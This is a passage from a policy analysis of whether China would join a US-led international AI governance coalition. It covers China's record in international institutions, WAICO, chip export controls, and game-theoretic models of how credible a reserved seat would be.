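In 2019 China co-sponsored a Russian resolution to begin work on a UN cybercrime treaty. The General Assembly passed it by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions, over the opposition of the United States and most of Europe. Western governments then joined the negotiations so as not to leave the drafting to Russia and China. The Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024. China signed it at the Hanoi ceremony in October 2025, but the United States did not.

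China's effort produced a UN treaty that resembles the Budapest Convention, which China had refused to join. The treaty bans many of the same acts, such as breaking into computer systems and intercepting private data, and borrows much of the convention's approach to evidence. It leaves out the convention's rule on reaching data abroad without the other government's involvement, and negotiators dropped most of the additional crimes that Russia had wanted. China thus accepted much of the Western text once it had taken part in the negotiations and the clause it disliked was gone. The case cannot show which of those two changes mattered more.

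The Hague Code of Conduct suggests that taking part in the drafting is not always enough to bring China in. Countries that subscribe to this voluntary 2002 code give notice of their missile and space launches and report each year on their missile policies. China took part in discussions of the draft but stayed out, saying some of its concerns "had not been solved". It voted for UN resolutions supporting the code from 2004 to 2008 and has abstained since 2010.

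Bondaz and colleagues attribute this mainly to China's preference for secrecy about its missiles. China has a smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States or Russia and may think uncertainty helps protect it. Yet it has agreed to exchange launch notices with Russia, so its objection is to sharing the information widely. If China treats its largest AI data centres as military secrets too, it might not join even a code with no penalties and no vote on admission.

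### Which factor matters most

China's success in joining has varied most clearly with the admission rule. Where no single member could block it, China entered all four bodies it decided to join. Where admission needed consensus, it entered the NSG quickly and the WTO after fifteen years, and it is still outside the MTCR and the CPTPP. This comparison is partly circular, because under an open rule China's entry depended almost entirely on its own decision. States also tend to choose open rules when they want everyone to join, and consensus when newcomers would share in something they value.

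Trust best explains why results differed among the bodies that use consensus. It is the clearest difference between the two decisions of 2004, and it probably explains part of the wait at the CPTPP. But trust was not essential at the IAEA, which admitted China when few governments trusted its nuclear export policy, under a rule that did not require them all to agree.

The other factors mattered in fewer cases. Payment helped bring China into the Montreal Protocol, whose members needed it to change its behaviour, but at the WTO China made most of the concessions. Recognition of its rank made the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA more attractive to China but did not determine when it joined. Taiwan's loss of the China seat made it possible for China to join bodies tied to the UN in the 1970s, but it cannot explain why the NSG admitted China and the MTCR refused it.

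Ten cases, counting the WTO, are too few to separate the effects of five factors that often occur together. The cases are also well-known episodes that left a public record, not a random sample, and it is easy to miss bodies that China quietly ignored or whose members discouraged it from applying. The rankings above are therefore judgements that a few more cases could change.

Another possible explanation is timing, which has little to do with the design of the clubs. China's six successful entries, counting the WTO, all came in or before 2004, when it was poorer and many Western governments hoped that membership would change it. Both of its unfinished applications began in 2004 or later. As China has grown stronger, it has had more to offer a club's members, but they have also had more reason to fear it. An AI coalition would consider China's application in these less favourable conditions.

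## Would China join AI rules it did not draft?

China would probably join an AI body founded by other countries if it could enter as an equal and keep control of its own developers. It has already signed several voluntary agreements led by other governments. It would probably turn down a junior seat in a US-led club that limited Chinese training runs, unless the seat came with a reliable supply of advanced chips.

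### What Beijing says

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of how China thinks the world should manage AI. In it, China opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI. It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, plainly a reference to the chip controls the United States had introduced a year earlier. China said all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size or social system, and supported UN talks on an international institution to govern the technology.

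Chinese officials have hardly changed their wording since. In August 2026, after Reuters reported on the draft US letter asking partners to choose, the foreign ministry's spokesman said that China opposed taking sides and "bloc confrontation" in AI, according to Xinhua's Russian service. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI a "shared asset of humanity" and said there should be no "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026).

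A reserved seat would partly answer this objection, since a club that China can join is less exclusive. But the seat would not satisfy the demand for equal rights if the founders kept a permanent majority, as they would in MacAskill's plan. A club that enforced its rules by withholding chips would also use the coercive measures that China condemns, even if it invited China on the first day.

Beijing doesn't object to every small group. It belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that issued a statement on AI governance in 2025. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classify that statement as the work of a club. Beijing's official statements are therefore a better guide to which groups it will criticise than to which it would join.

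China continued to deal with Washington despite the criticism. Three days after Mao's reply, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions. China is currently more willing than the United States, at least publicly, to discuss international rules.

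### What China has signed

China's record at meetings that other governments convened is mixed. None of the texts below is binding.

| Meeting or text | Convener | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministers' statement on AI safety, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| Paris statement on inclusive AI, February 2025 | France and India | Signed | Refused |
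| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | Signed | Signed |
| Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Netherlands | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | United States | Did not endorse | Wrote it |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | South Korea | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Spain | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

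Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit as a guest, and China signed a declaration, drafted under British leadership, that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, Britain held a smaller session on the practical work of testing models before release and left China out.

At the Seoul summit six months later, ministers promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, which was more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. China did not sign, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined a separate set of safety commitments for developers. The Chinese government's reasons are unclear. It may have disliked the thresholds, the conveners or its treatment at Bletchley.

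An aversion to safety language does not explain the difference. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored 15 AI governance texts and institutions with this index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means more emphasis on China's usual themes, and a negative score more on Western ones. China signed the Bletchley text, which scored −1.0, but not the Seoul text, which scored −0.5 and was therefore closer to China's priorities. WAICO scored +2.0, the joint highest. The scores are rough, partly because Guey and colleagues had only a founding statement for WAICO but negotiated legal texts for several of the others.

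On military AI, China has agreed more readily with Washington than with larger groups. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, among many other things. Two months later, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account of the meeting records only Xi's general call for human control. China may have disliked other parts of the blueprint, but dealing directly with Washington also confirms its status as an equal.

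In March 2024, China co-sponsored a US-drafted UN General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both governments were already UN members and could negotiate the wording. This fits the cybercrime case, in which China accepted much of a Western approach after taking part in the drafting.

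These signatures required very little of China. They show that it does not automatically reject rules written elsewhere, but they are weak evidence that it would join a treaty that would send inspectors to Chinese data centres.

### A safety institute for talking to foreigners

Three months after the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, without China, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the Paris summit. They described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of it, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

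CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at its centre. Its leading figures include the former vice-minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not appear to test frontier models itself, but several of its member institutions do. Some of their tests resemble Western ones, such as checks on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals.

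China has usually preferred to discuss AI at the UN, but CnAISDA gives it a way to work with other countries' institutes elsewhere. If the existing network invited China, Beijing would already have an obvious organisation to send.

However, CnAISDA could not promise much on China's behalf. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claims of government support credible but its exact relationship with the government unclear, and it has no evident power over Chinese developers. The researchers think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, while the government's immediate priority was economic growth.

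Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) are more sceptical, arguing in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China has so far viewed model safety mainly as protecting the regime. For example, a government think tank that is a CnAISDA member has a safety benchmark with a category for politically sensitive content, including territorial sovereignty. A common standard could leave such content to each country and cover only dangers that everyone recognises, such as help with chemical weapons. China would find that easier to accept than Amodei's condition that members reject AI-powered repression.

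Some Chinese scientists would go much further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists called for "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems improving themselves without human approval. They proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their regulations met common standards. This is close to the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed, which also penalizes countries by denying them market access. The scientists did not speak for Beijing, but their statement shows that some Chinese scientists also support conditional market access.

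Fu Ying put more weight on politics, saying at the Paris summit that worsening relations between the United States and China were hurting joint work on AI risks. If she is right, China's decision about joining a coalition would depend partly on matters that no AI treaty could settle.

### WAICO as an outside option

China's most visible alternative to a Western club is WAICO. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)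 counts 38 founding members.

WAICO is itself a founding club, but its membership is broadly open. Foreign Minister Wang Yi welcomed "all parties" a month before the signing (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Guey and colleagues found that WAICO's proposed design combined three features that no existing multilateral body combined: any state could join, members would not have to share particular values, and the agenda would centre on development. They describe this as accepting vague common principles in return for a large membership.

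Many governments want what WAICO promises. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments ranked help building their AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and said that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

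WAICO's powers look modest. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the regional communications body RCC, lists its objectives as more cooperation, wider access to AI, and safe and ethical technology. None of these objectives would require a member to open a data centre to inspection or limit a training run. When China first proposed the organisation, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

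In June 2026 Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for its institutional machinery, because it had no secretariat, budget or voting rules, and noted that nobody had settled who would pay or decide. WAICO now has a treaty and named founders, but in November it was still preparing to become fully operational. China was the first founder to ratify the treaty, and Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported on 19 November that Russia's government had accepted it. Xi has also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, or about 1,000 a year.

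WAICO gives China an alternative to joining a Western-led coalition, with a leading role, a sympathetic audience and a place to promote its standards. It would also make accepting a junior seat in such a coalition embarrassing, because China would have to explain to WAICO's members why it had joined a group it had called exclusive. But WAICO can't supply advanced chips, because its members don't make them in quantity, and it can't show China what is happening inside American laboratories, because the United States isn't a member.

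### Strong models, scarce chips

Chinese developers make many of their best models open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Wong and Fedasiuk warn that these cheap models are spreading quickly and could entrench Chinese standards in other countries. Because China has strong models of its own, it has little need for American ones, and other countries that fear losing access to American models can turn to Chinese ones.

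American models are still useful to Chinese companies. Anthropic would not be proposing to stop them from training on those models' outputs if they gained nothing from it. But China would hardly accept limits on its own frontier training in return for the restricted access that MacAskill's plan offers non-members.

Foreign chips, however, are valuable to China, because the United States has about five times its share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures. Washington has been making those chips harder to get. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, fearing that they would reach China. China called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic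 coercion"* (2026). That week Nvidia's interim chief executive told shareholders that the company had stopped shipping its licensed H200 chips to China, as a reporter noted in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 18, 2026* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls were still in dispute after the Shenzhen meeting.

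However, Chinese officials do not want American chips unconditionally. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The government wanted them to support domestic suppliers, and it had reason to fear depending on a product that Washington could cut off. One-off sales would do little to change the government's position, but a treaty right to buy chips for many years might, if China trusted it.

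The November rule suggests why China might not join. Singapore had helped found Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration one day before the rule came out. If membership did not exempt Singapore from new licence requirements, China could hardly expect better treatment.

The table shows what each possible benefit of a seat would probably be worth to China today. These valuations are judgements, and the chip row would change most if Chinese chipmakers caught up with Nvidia.

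| Benefit of a seat | What China has without it | Probable value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Secure supply of advanced chips | Chinese chips and restricted imports | High |
| Inspection of American data centres | Nothing comparable | High, but inspectors would come to China too |
| A say in testing standards | Its own evaluators, the UN and WAICO | Moderate, and higher if its companies needed certificates to sell abroad |
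| Access to American models | Strong models of its own | Low |
| Warnings of AI incidents | An agreed channel with Washington | Low |
| Prestige | Founding role in WAICO and a seat at the UN | Low, or negative if the seat was visibly junior |

### The case that China would join

China has a shortage of AI chips that only the United States and its partners can relieve. A coalition that offered enough chips could let Chinese companies train and sell more AI than they could alone, even under common safety rules. China made a similar exchange when it joined the WTO, accepting unequal terms in return for secure access to foreign markets.

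China may also want some of the rules for their own sake. Its leaders talk about keeping AI under human control, and some of its most prominent scientists want limits on dangerous systems. If Beijing believed that an American company might lose control of a model, the right to inspect American data centres would be very valuable to it. China couldn't obtain that right through WAICO, and an incident channel would warn it only after something had gone wrong.

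China's conduct elsewhere supports this argument. It has joined bodies founded without it when no single member could keep it out, and it has signed AI declarations that other governments drafted. In September 2026 it also agreed with the United States to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

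For China to join, the founders would first have to be willing to sell it advanced chips, which current American policy forbids. The entry terms would have to cover conduct that inspectors could check, such as the size of training runs, and not China's political system. China would also need enough votes to protect itself from rule changes, and inspections would have to be mutual. Its leaders would have to consider catastrophic risk urgent enough to justify slower growth. Singer and colleagues found little sign of that in 2025, although a serious accident could quickly change the leaders' minds.

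### The case that it would stay out

From Beijing's point of view, a US-led club would ask China to stop catching up. The founders would already have the most computing power and experience, so a common limit would preserve their lead. Chinese leaders would be hard to persuade that the purpose was safety when the same governments had spent years restricting chip sales to stay ahead. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as *competitive regime creation*, in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to contest the existing rules. Having just chosen this course, China is unlikely to apply to join a US-led club as a junior member.

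China also has less need to settle now than it had in 1999. Its models are competitive, its chip industry is growing, and it can get some protection from accidents by talking to Washington directly. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites experts who see room for bilateral cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the mistrust. Every such agreement gives China a benefit of coalition membership without the duties.

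Inspection would be the hardest duty for China to accept. China has refused even to give notice of its missile launches under the Hague Code, and it may consider its largest data centres just as sensitive. Foreign inspectors could discover how many chips China had, where they came from and how well Chinese alternatives worked. American officials could use that information to tighten export controls.

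This case is strongest if Chinese companies can stay close to the frontier with much less computing power. If the compute gap instead leaves them further behind each year, China will lose more by staying out. The case also assumes that the founders will offer no more than they do today. Few of the proposals to limit frontier training promise China chips, and none gives it an equal vote.

For a club with strict limits, the case that China would stay out is stronger at present, because its conditions already hold and those for joining mostly do not. The case for joining is stronger for shared testing methods. China would not have to give up a model or reveal how many chips it had, several of its institutions already do similar work, and exporters would benefit from certificates that foreign customers accepted. Tanner and colleagues report that at a UN agency's summit in July 2026, one of these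 institutions launched an initiative inviting organisations around the world to pool their methods for evaluating models. Inviting China to join the existing network of institutes, with the same rights as other members, would be an easy way to find out whether it would accept.

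## What would make a reserved seat credible?

A reserved seat is credible if China can expect the founders to honour it even when they would rather not. Because of the commitment problem, Chinese officials would expect the founders to set harder terms for entry, or refuse it, once the club was strong. The founders could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to give up some control over admission, and several existing treaties show how.

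### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of the commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing cannot credibly promise not to use that power later.

This example applies his model to invented numbers. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war takes everything. Each state now has a 50% chance of winning, but from next year the rising state's chance will be 70%. War would reduce the declining state's payoff by 2.

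If the declining state fights now, it can expect 3 (half of 10, minus 2). If it waits, the rising state can give it at most 1 this year. From next year, a war would be worth only 1 to the declining state (30% of 10, minus 2), so the rising state will offer no more than that, an offer worth 0.9 today. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.9, and the declining state fights. Both states would have preferred a permanent division that gave the declining state 40% each year, worth 4 to it and 6 to the rising state. But nobody can hold the rising state to that division once it is stronger.

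Neither state in this example misjudges the other's motives. China could likewise believe that today's founders meant what they said and still expect them to bargain harder once they could. Instead of waiting, it could train models faster or build up WAICO without going to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the most extreme case, in which one state is about to develop superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk that another would attack first.

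The problem is worse when the concession itself changes the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. If China stopped training frontier models to qualify for membership, it would similarly weaken its position in the talks on its entry. Fearon adds that the problem arises only if even the smallest possible concession changes the balance sharply, so a club could reduce the risk by letting the two sides trade concessions in small steps.

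Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found a further difficulty: when governments expect a deal to last, it is easier to enforce but can take longer to negotiate. A government that cheats would lose many years of cooperation, but good terms are also worth more, so each side holds out longer for them. In one version of the model, halving the rate at which governments discount the future doubles the expected delay. Long delays are not inevitable, though. In another example, where winning the dispute is worth 20% more than losing it and leaders discount the future by 10% a year, they settle within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium.

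A permanent guarantee of entry to an AI club would be worth more to China than a temporary one, because China would have more reason to rely on it. But it would be harder to negotiate, so the founders would take longer to agree on it.

### The founders' doubts about China

The founders would face a commitment problem too, because China might break the rules once it had what it wanted. They could not easily take back delivered chips or secrets that Chinese officials had learned. If the club worked by consensus, China could also block new rules and perhaps its own punishment.

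Some American politicians already think this way. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Semafor asked senators about plans for AI talks with China. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought intellectual property theft was likely. Andy Kim, another Democrat, was open to talks but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks. All three were commenting on a dialogue, which would give China far less than membership would.

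Suppose the founders gain 4 if China joins and keeps the rules, and lose 6 if it joins and breaks them. They should admit China only if they think the chance of compliance is above 60%. If inspectors could catch a breach early enough to reduce the loss to 1, that threshold would fall to 20%. Good inspection can therefore replace much of the trust the founders lack, but only if the founders can act on what inspectors find, for example by cutting off further chips.

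China wants a guaranteed seat before it limits its training, while the founders want to see those limits working before they guarantee anything.

### How likely would admission have to be?

A simple calculation shows what China would need to believe. All the numbers in it are invented. China will comply with the club's rules and wait for admission if

pV − C > W

where p is the chance of admission, V is the value of the seat, C is the cost of complying in the meantime, and W is what China can get by staying out. If V is 10, C is 3 and W is 2, p must be above 0.5.

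Now suppose that admission needs consensus and that each member has a 5% chance of blocking China, whatever the others do. With nine members, the chance that nobody blocks is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, so China waits. That chance falls as the club grows, and China stops waiting once there are more than 13 members. With 24 members it is about 0.29, and China would wait only if each member's chance of blocking were below about 2.8%.

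This calculation treats the members' decisions as independent, but they would not be. A crisis over Taiwan might turn all of them against China at once, and many would follow Washington. Suppose each member still has a 5% chance of refusing, but this includes a 4% chance of a crisis in which every member refuses. The chance of admission rises to 0.87 with nine members and 0.75 with 24, because the refusals tend to happen together. The table compares this with a rule that admits China unless two-thirds of the members object.

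| Admission rule | Members' refusals | Chance with 9 members | Chance with 24 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must agree | Independent | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Everyone must agree | Mostly from a shared crisis | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Two-thirds must object | Independent | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Two-thirds must object | Mostly from a shared crisis | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Changing the voting rule therefore protects China well against one awkward member but hardly at all against a crisis that turns everyone against it.

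Members would not be equally likely to refuse, either. Davis and Wilf argue in *Joining the Club* that political ties explain who joined GATT and the WTO better than gains from trade do, and that discretionary entry rules let members pick countries that suit their foreign policy. If the United States had a 60% chance of blocking China, p could not exceed 0.4, however friendly the other members were. A member might also threaten to block China only to win a concession, and a refusal might not be final, since China could apply again.

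The formula also assumes that China loses its outside option by waiting. If China could comply, be refused and still get the payoff of 2 it would have had outside, p would need to be only 0.375. China would lose that fallback if the founders made it leave WAICO before they decided on its application.

Founders may nevertheless like an applicant to be unsure how much it must reform to join. Schneider and Urpelainen (2012), in *Accession Rules for International Institutions*, show formally that powerful members can benefit from a unanimity rule, even though weak members can use it to demand payments. An applicant that does not know how much reform the weak members will insist on may reform more than necessary to be safe, but only if membership is valuable enough.

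That condition matters a great deal for China. Suppose extra reforms would raise the burden of reform from 3 to 5 and China's chance of admission from 0.63 to 0.9. If the seat is worth 10, the extra reforms increase China's expected gain from 3.3 to 4, so it makes them. If the seat is worth only 6, China can expect 0.8 without them and 0.4 with them, both worse than the 2 it gets by staying out. Uncertainty about admission would therefore drive away a reluctant applicant, even if it made a keen one work harder, and China has become more reluctant since it negotiated with the WTO.

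### What the founders could give up

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that an organisation's rules can help keep cooperation stable while power shifts between its members. Each safeguard below would require the founders to give something up. That is part of its value, because in Fearon's 1995 model an announcement that requires no sacrifice has no effect on what the other side does. A state can prove it is serious only by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would find too great.

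**A reserved seat would be more credible if the entry criteria were fixed in advance.** Intelsat's test, membership of the International Telecommunication Union, was unusually clear. Its 1964 treaty, printed in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), also required any later permanent arrangements to be open to the same countries. However, latecomers had to accept whatever financial conditions Intelsat's committee set, and the voting rule let the United States veto those conditions. An AI club would need to fix its financial conditions in advance as well as its membership test.

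The founders would lose the freedom to react to events. A country might meet a limit on training computation while doing something dangerous that nobody had foreseen, or the limit might become too loose as algorithms improved. The founders could write down a formula for updating the limit, but if they could change the formula at will, China would again have no assurance that meeting the conditions would get it the seat.

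**Admission by default.** MacAskill's plan would admit new members unless a supermajority objects. The closest example in an existing treaty concerns mining permits. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to govern mining beneath the high seas, and the *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) revised its rules. When the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Authority's Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of the Council's chambers, or groups of states. If the Council doesn't act within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan goes ahead.

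A rule like this would have spared China much of its wait to join the Missile Technology Control Regime and the CPTPP, where members could keep it out by not deciding. But the founders might have to admit China when most of them opposed it, which legislators in Washington would find hard to approve. The rule also protects China less if votes are allocated by investment and the United States holds most of them.

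**A neutral judge of compliance.** Under the same agreement, a dispute over a rejected mining plan goes to the Convention's dispute settlement procedures, so the Council does not have the last word on whether its refusal was lawful. For AI, a panel of engineers from countries outside the club could check whether an applicant's training runs had stayed below a limit. The panel could not sensibly decide whether the applicant was trustworthy, so this remedy works only with measurable criteria.

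The founders could disable the panel by leaving it without enough members, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. The treaty could provide that, if they did, the inspectors' latest finding would stand. That would remove the reward for obstruction, but the founders would have to accept that outsiders could overrule them on a matter of national security.

Offering China observer status from the start could make a reserved seat more credible. Intelsat let governments that had signed but not yet approved the treaty send an observer with "the right to speak but not to vote". This right ended nine months after the treaty opened for signature, so governments could not use it to put off a decision indefinitely. The 1994 seabed agreement went further by letting some states take part as provisional members before they ratified.

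China could observe work on testing methods without much risk to anyone. The founders would speak less freely in front of Chinese officials, and would probably move sensitive discussions elsewhere. They would give up little by granting observer status, so China could not infer much from it about whether they meant to admit China as a member. Observer status would mainly help Chinese experts learn the rules before they had to apply them, which would shorten the accession.

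A trustee outside the founders' control could hold votes or equity for China until China qualified. Intelsat's founders achieved something similar more simply by agreeing in advance that their shares would shrink as others joined. If newcomers took the full 17% open to them, each founder would keep 83% of its original share, and the American share would fall from 61% to about 50.6%.

The United States would have kept a bare majority, but important decisions also needed votes worth at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. If all the newcomers sided with the United States, their 17% would have let it outvote the Europeans, so they had something to bargain with. China could rarely expect to provide such deciding votes in an American-led AI club. It would need a larger share of the votes or a right to block specific decisions, such as changes to its own entry terms. Either would let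 a rival influence an organisation the founders had paid for.

**A review of the rules on entry.** Intelsat's founders tied their review to the technology by requiring the committee to recommend permanent arrangements within a year of the first global system starting to operate, and no later than 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the parties were to aim for new rules by 1 January 1970. The permanent rules reduced American control but came three years late.

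The old rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the delay suited those who had done best under the old ones. An AI club could reverse this by making any restriction on entry expire unless members renewed it. MacAskill's review has a different weakness. It might come as late as five years after the project developed AGI, when the founders would need China least. A review before the project's largest training runs would be worth more to China. But frequent reviews would make companies and governments slower to invest, and China might fear that the founders would use the reviews to tighten the rules.

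A coalition could **pay benefits in stages**, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did with China. From 1999 the fund paid China in instalments to close its CFC factories, and further payments depended on evidence that production had fallen. Neither side had to trust the other with the whole bargain at once, which fits Fearon's point about small concessions.

If China received 3 of the seat's value of 10 as soon as it began to comply, the chance of admission in the earlier calculation would need to be only about 0.29 instead of 0.5. A club of 24 with independent vetoes just reaches that level. An AI club might begin with shared safety research, then certify Chinese products, then sell China a fixed number of chips each year while inspectors kept access to its data centres. China might collect the early benefits and leave before the burdensome duties began, but the founders could limit this risk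 by matching each benefit to a step China had already taken.

### A seat held for the United States

The 1994 seabed agreement reserved a seat for the United States, which has never taken it. The United States and other industrialised countries had objected to the original rules on seabed mining, so the agreement made large concessions with the stated aim of making universal participation easier. Member states no longer had to finance the International Seabed Authority's own mining business, and the original rules on technology transfer and production limits no longer applied. Each chamber of the Authority's Council also gained the power to block important decisions.

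The agreement guaranteed a Council seat to the state with the largest economy on the day the Convention took effect. As UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had* explains, this gave the United States a permanent seat without naming it. Because the date is fixed, the United States would keep the seat even if China's economy became larger. The promise is about as firm as the drafters could make it, because members who change their minds cannot vote to give the seat to another state.

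The United States took part provisionally until 1998 but has never ratified the Convention. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) reports that the country has begun to license commercial mining in the Pacific under its own law, while the Authority has not yet adopted rules for commercial extraction. The United States had the ships, companies and legal powers to mine alone, so the seat was worth less to it than the freedom to do so.

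In the formula's terms, the drafters had raised p almost to 1, but W was still too high. An AI club could make the same mistake with China by perfecting its entry rules while offering little that China could not get elsewhere. Mathlouthi argues that customary international law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution from its mining, although it is not a member. AI has no comparable body of settled customary law, so China would have few international duties on AI if it stayed outside the club.

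### Elections, chips and time

A new American administration could reverse its predecessor's promises. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, to which China was also a party, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. A formal treaty would be somewhat safer, but treaties usually allow withdrawal too. Any member could leave Intelsat, for example, three months after giving notice.

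Supporters of a reserved seat can reply that the promise need not depend wholly on Washington. If the rules let China join without American consent, a hostile president could avoid sharing the club with China only by leaving it and losing its other benefits. China would also keep the payments it had already received. The senators' answers to Semafor did not follow party lines, so a change of party would not necessarily end American support. This reply is only partly convincing, because most of what China wants from the club is American or depends on American technology. Without the United States, the seat might be worth too little to wait for.

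The chip controls are harder to reconcile with a reserved seat, because the founders would be inviting China to join while trying to keep it behind. O'Keefe and Belfield answer that the controls give the founders something to offer. That would be true if China could end them by meeting stated conditions. Under current policy it cannot, so keeping China behind looks like a permanent aim, and China has no reason to make concessions to get the controls lifted.

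The founders could make the invitation more believable by publishing a schedule that linked particular controls to particular steps by China, and by carrying out the first part before China had done much. They would fear that China would keep the chips and then break the rules. Scher and colleagues propose developing tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to help establish whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. If these worked, the founders could sell chips to China while keeping some control over their use. China would worry that Washington could use the same mechanisms to switch off Chinese data centres or spy on them.

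AI may also change faster than any accession can proceed. The burden of complying grows with time, which the simple formula omits. If it grows by 3 for each year of waiting, it reaches 9 over a three-year accession. Even if admission were certain, China would then gain only 1 by waiting, less than the 2 it could get outside. With these numbers, it would wait at most about two years and eight months.

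Scher and colleagues report that some independent experts' median forecasts for AI automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If China's accession took as long as its entry to the WTO, it would finish long after that. The founders' power might grow most when AI research is automated, so a promise to admit China afterwards would be the hardest to believe.

Accession can be fast, though. China joined the IAEA and the Nuclear Suppliers Group within four months of applying. An AI club could copy the seabed Council's default and admit an applicant automatically if members had not voted against it within 60 days of a favourable inspection. It could also give China some rights provisionally on the day it applied. The first inspection of China's data centres would probably take the longest, but it could begin before China applied. If the founders expected AGI within a year or two, even this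 process would be too slow, and they would do better to negotiate directly with Beijing.

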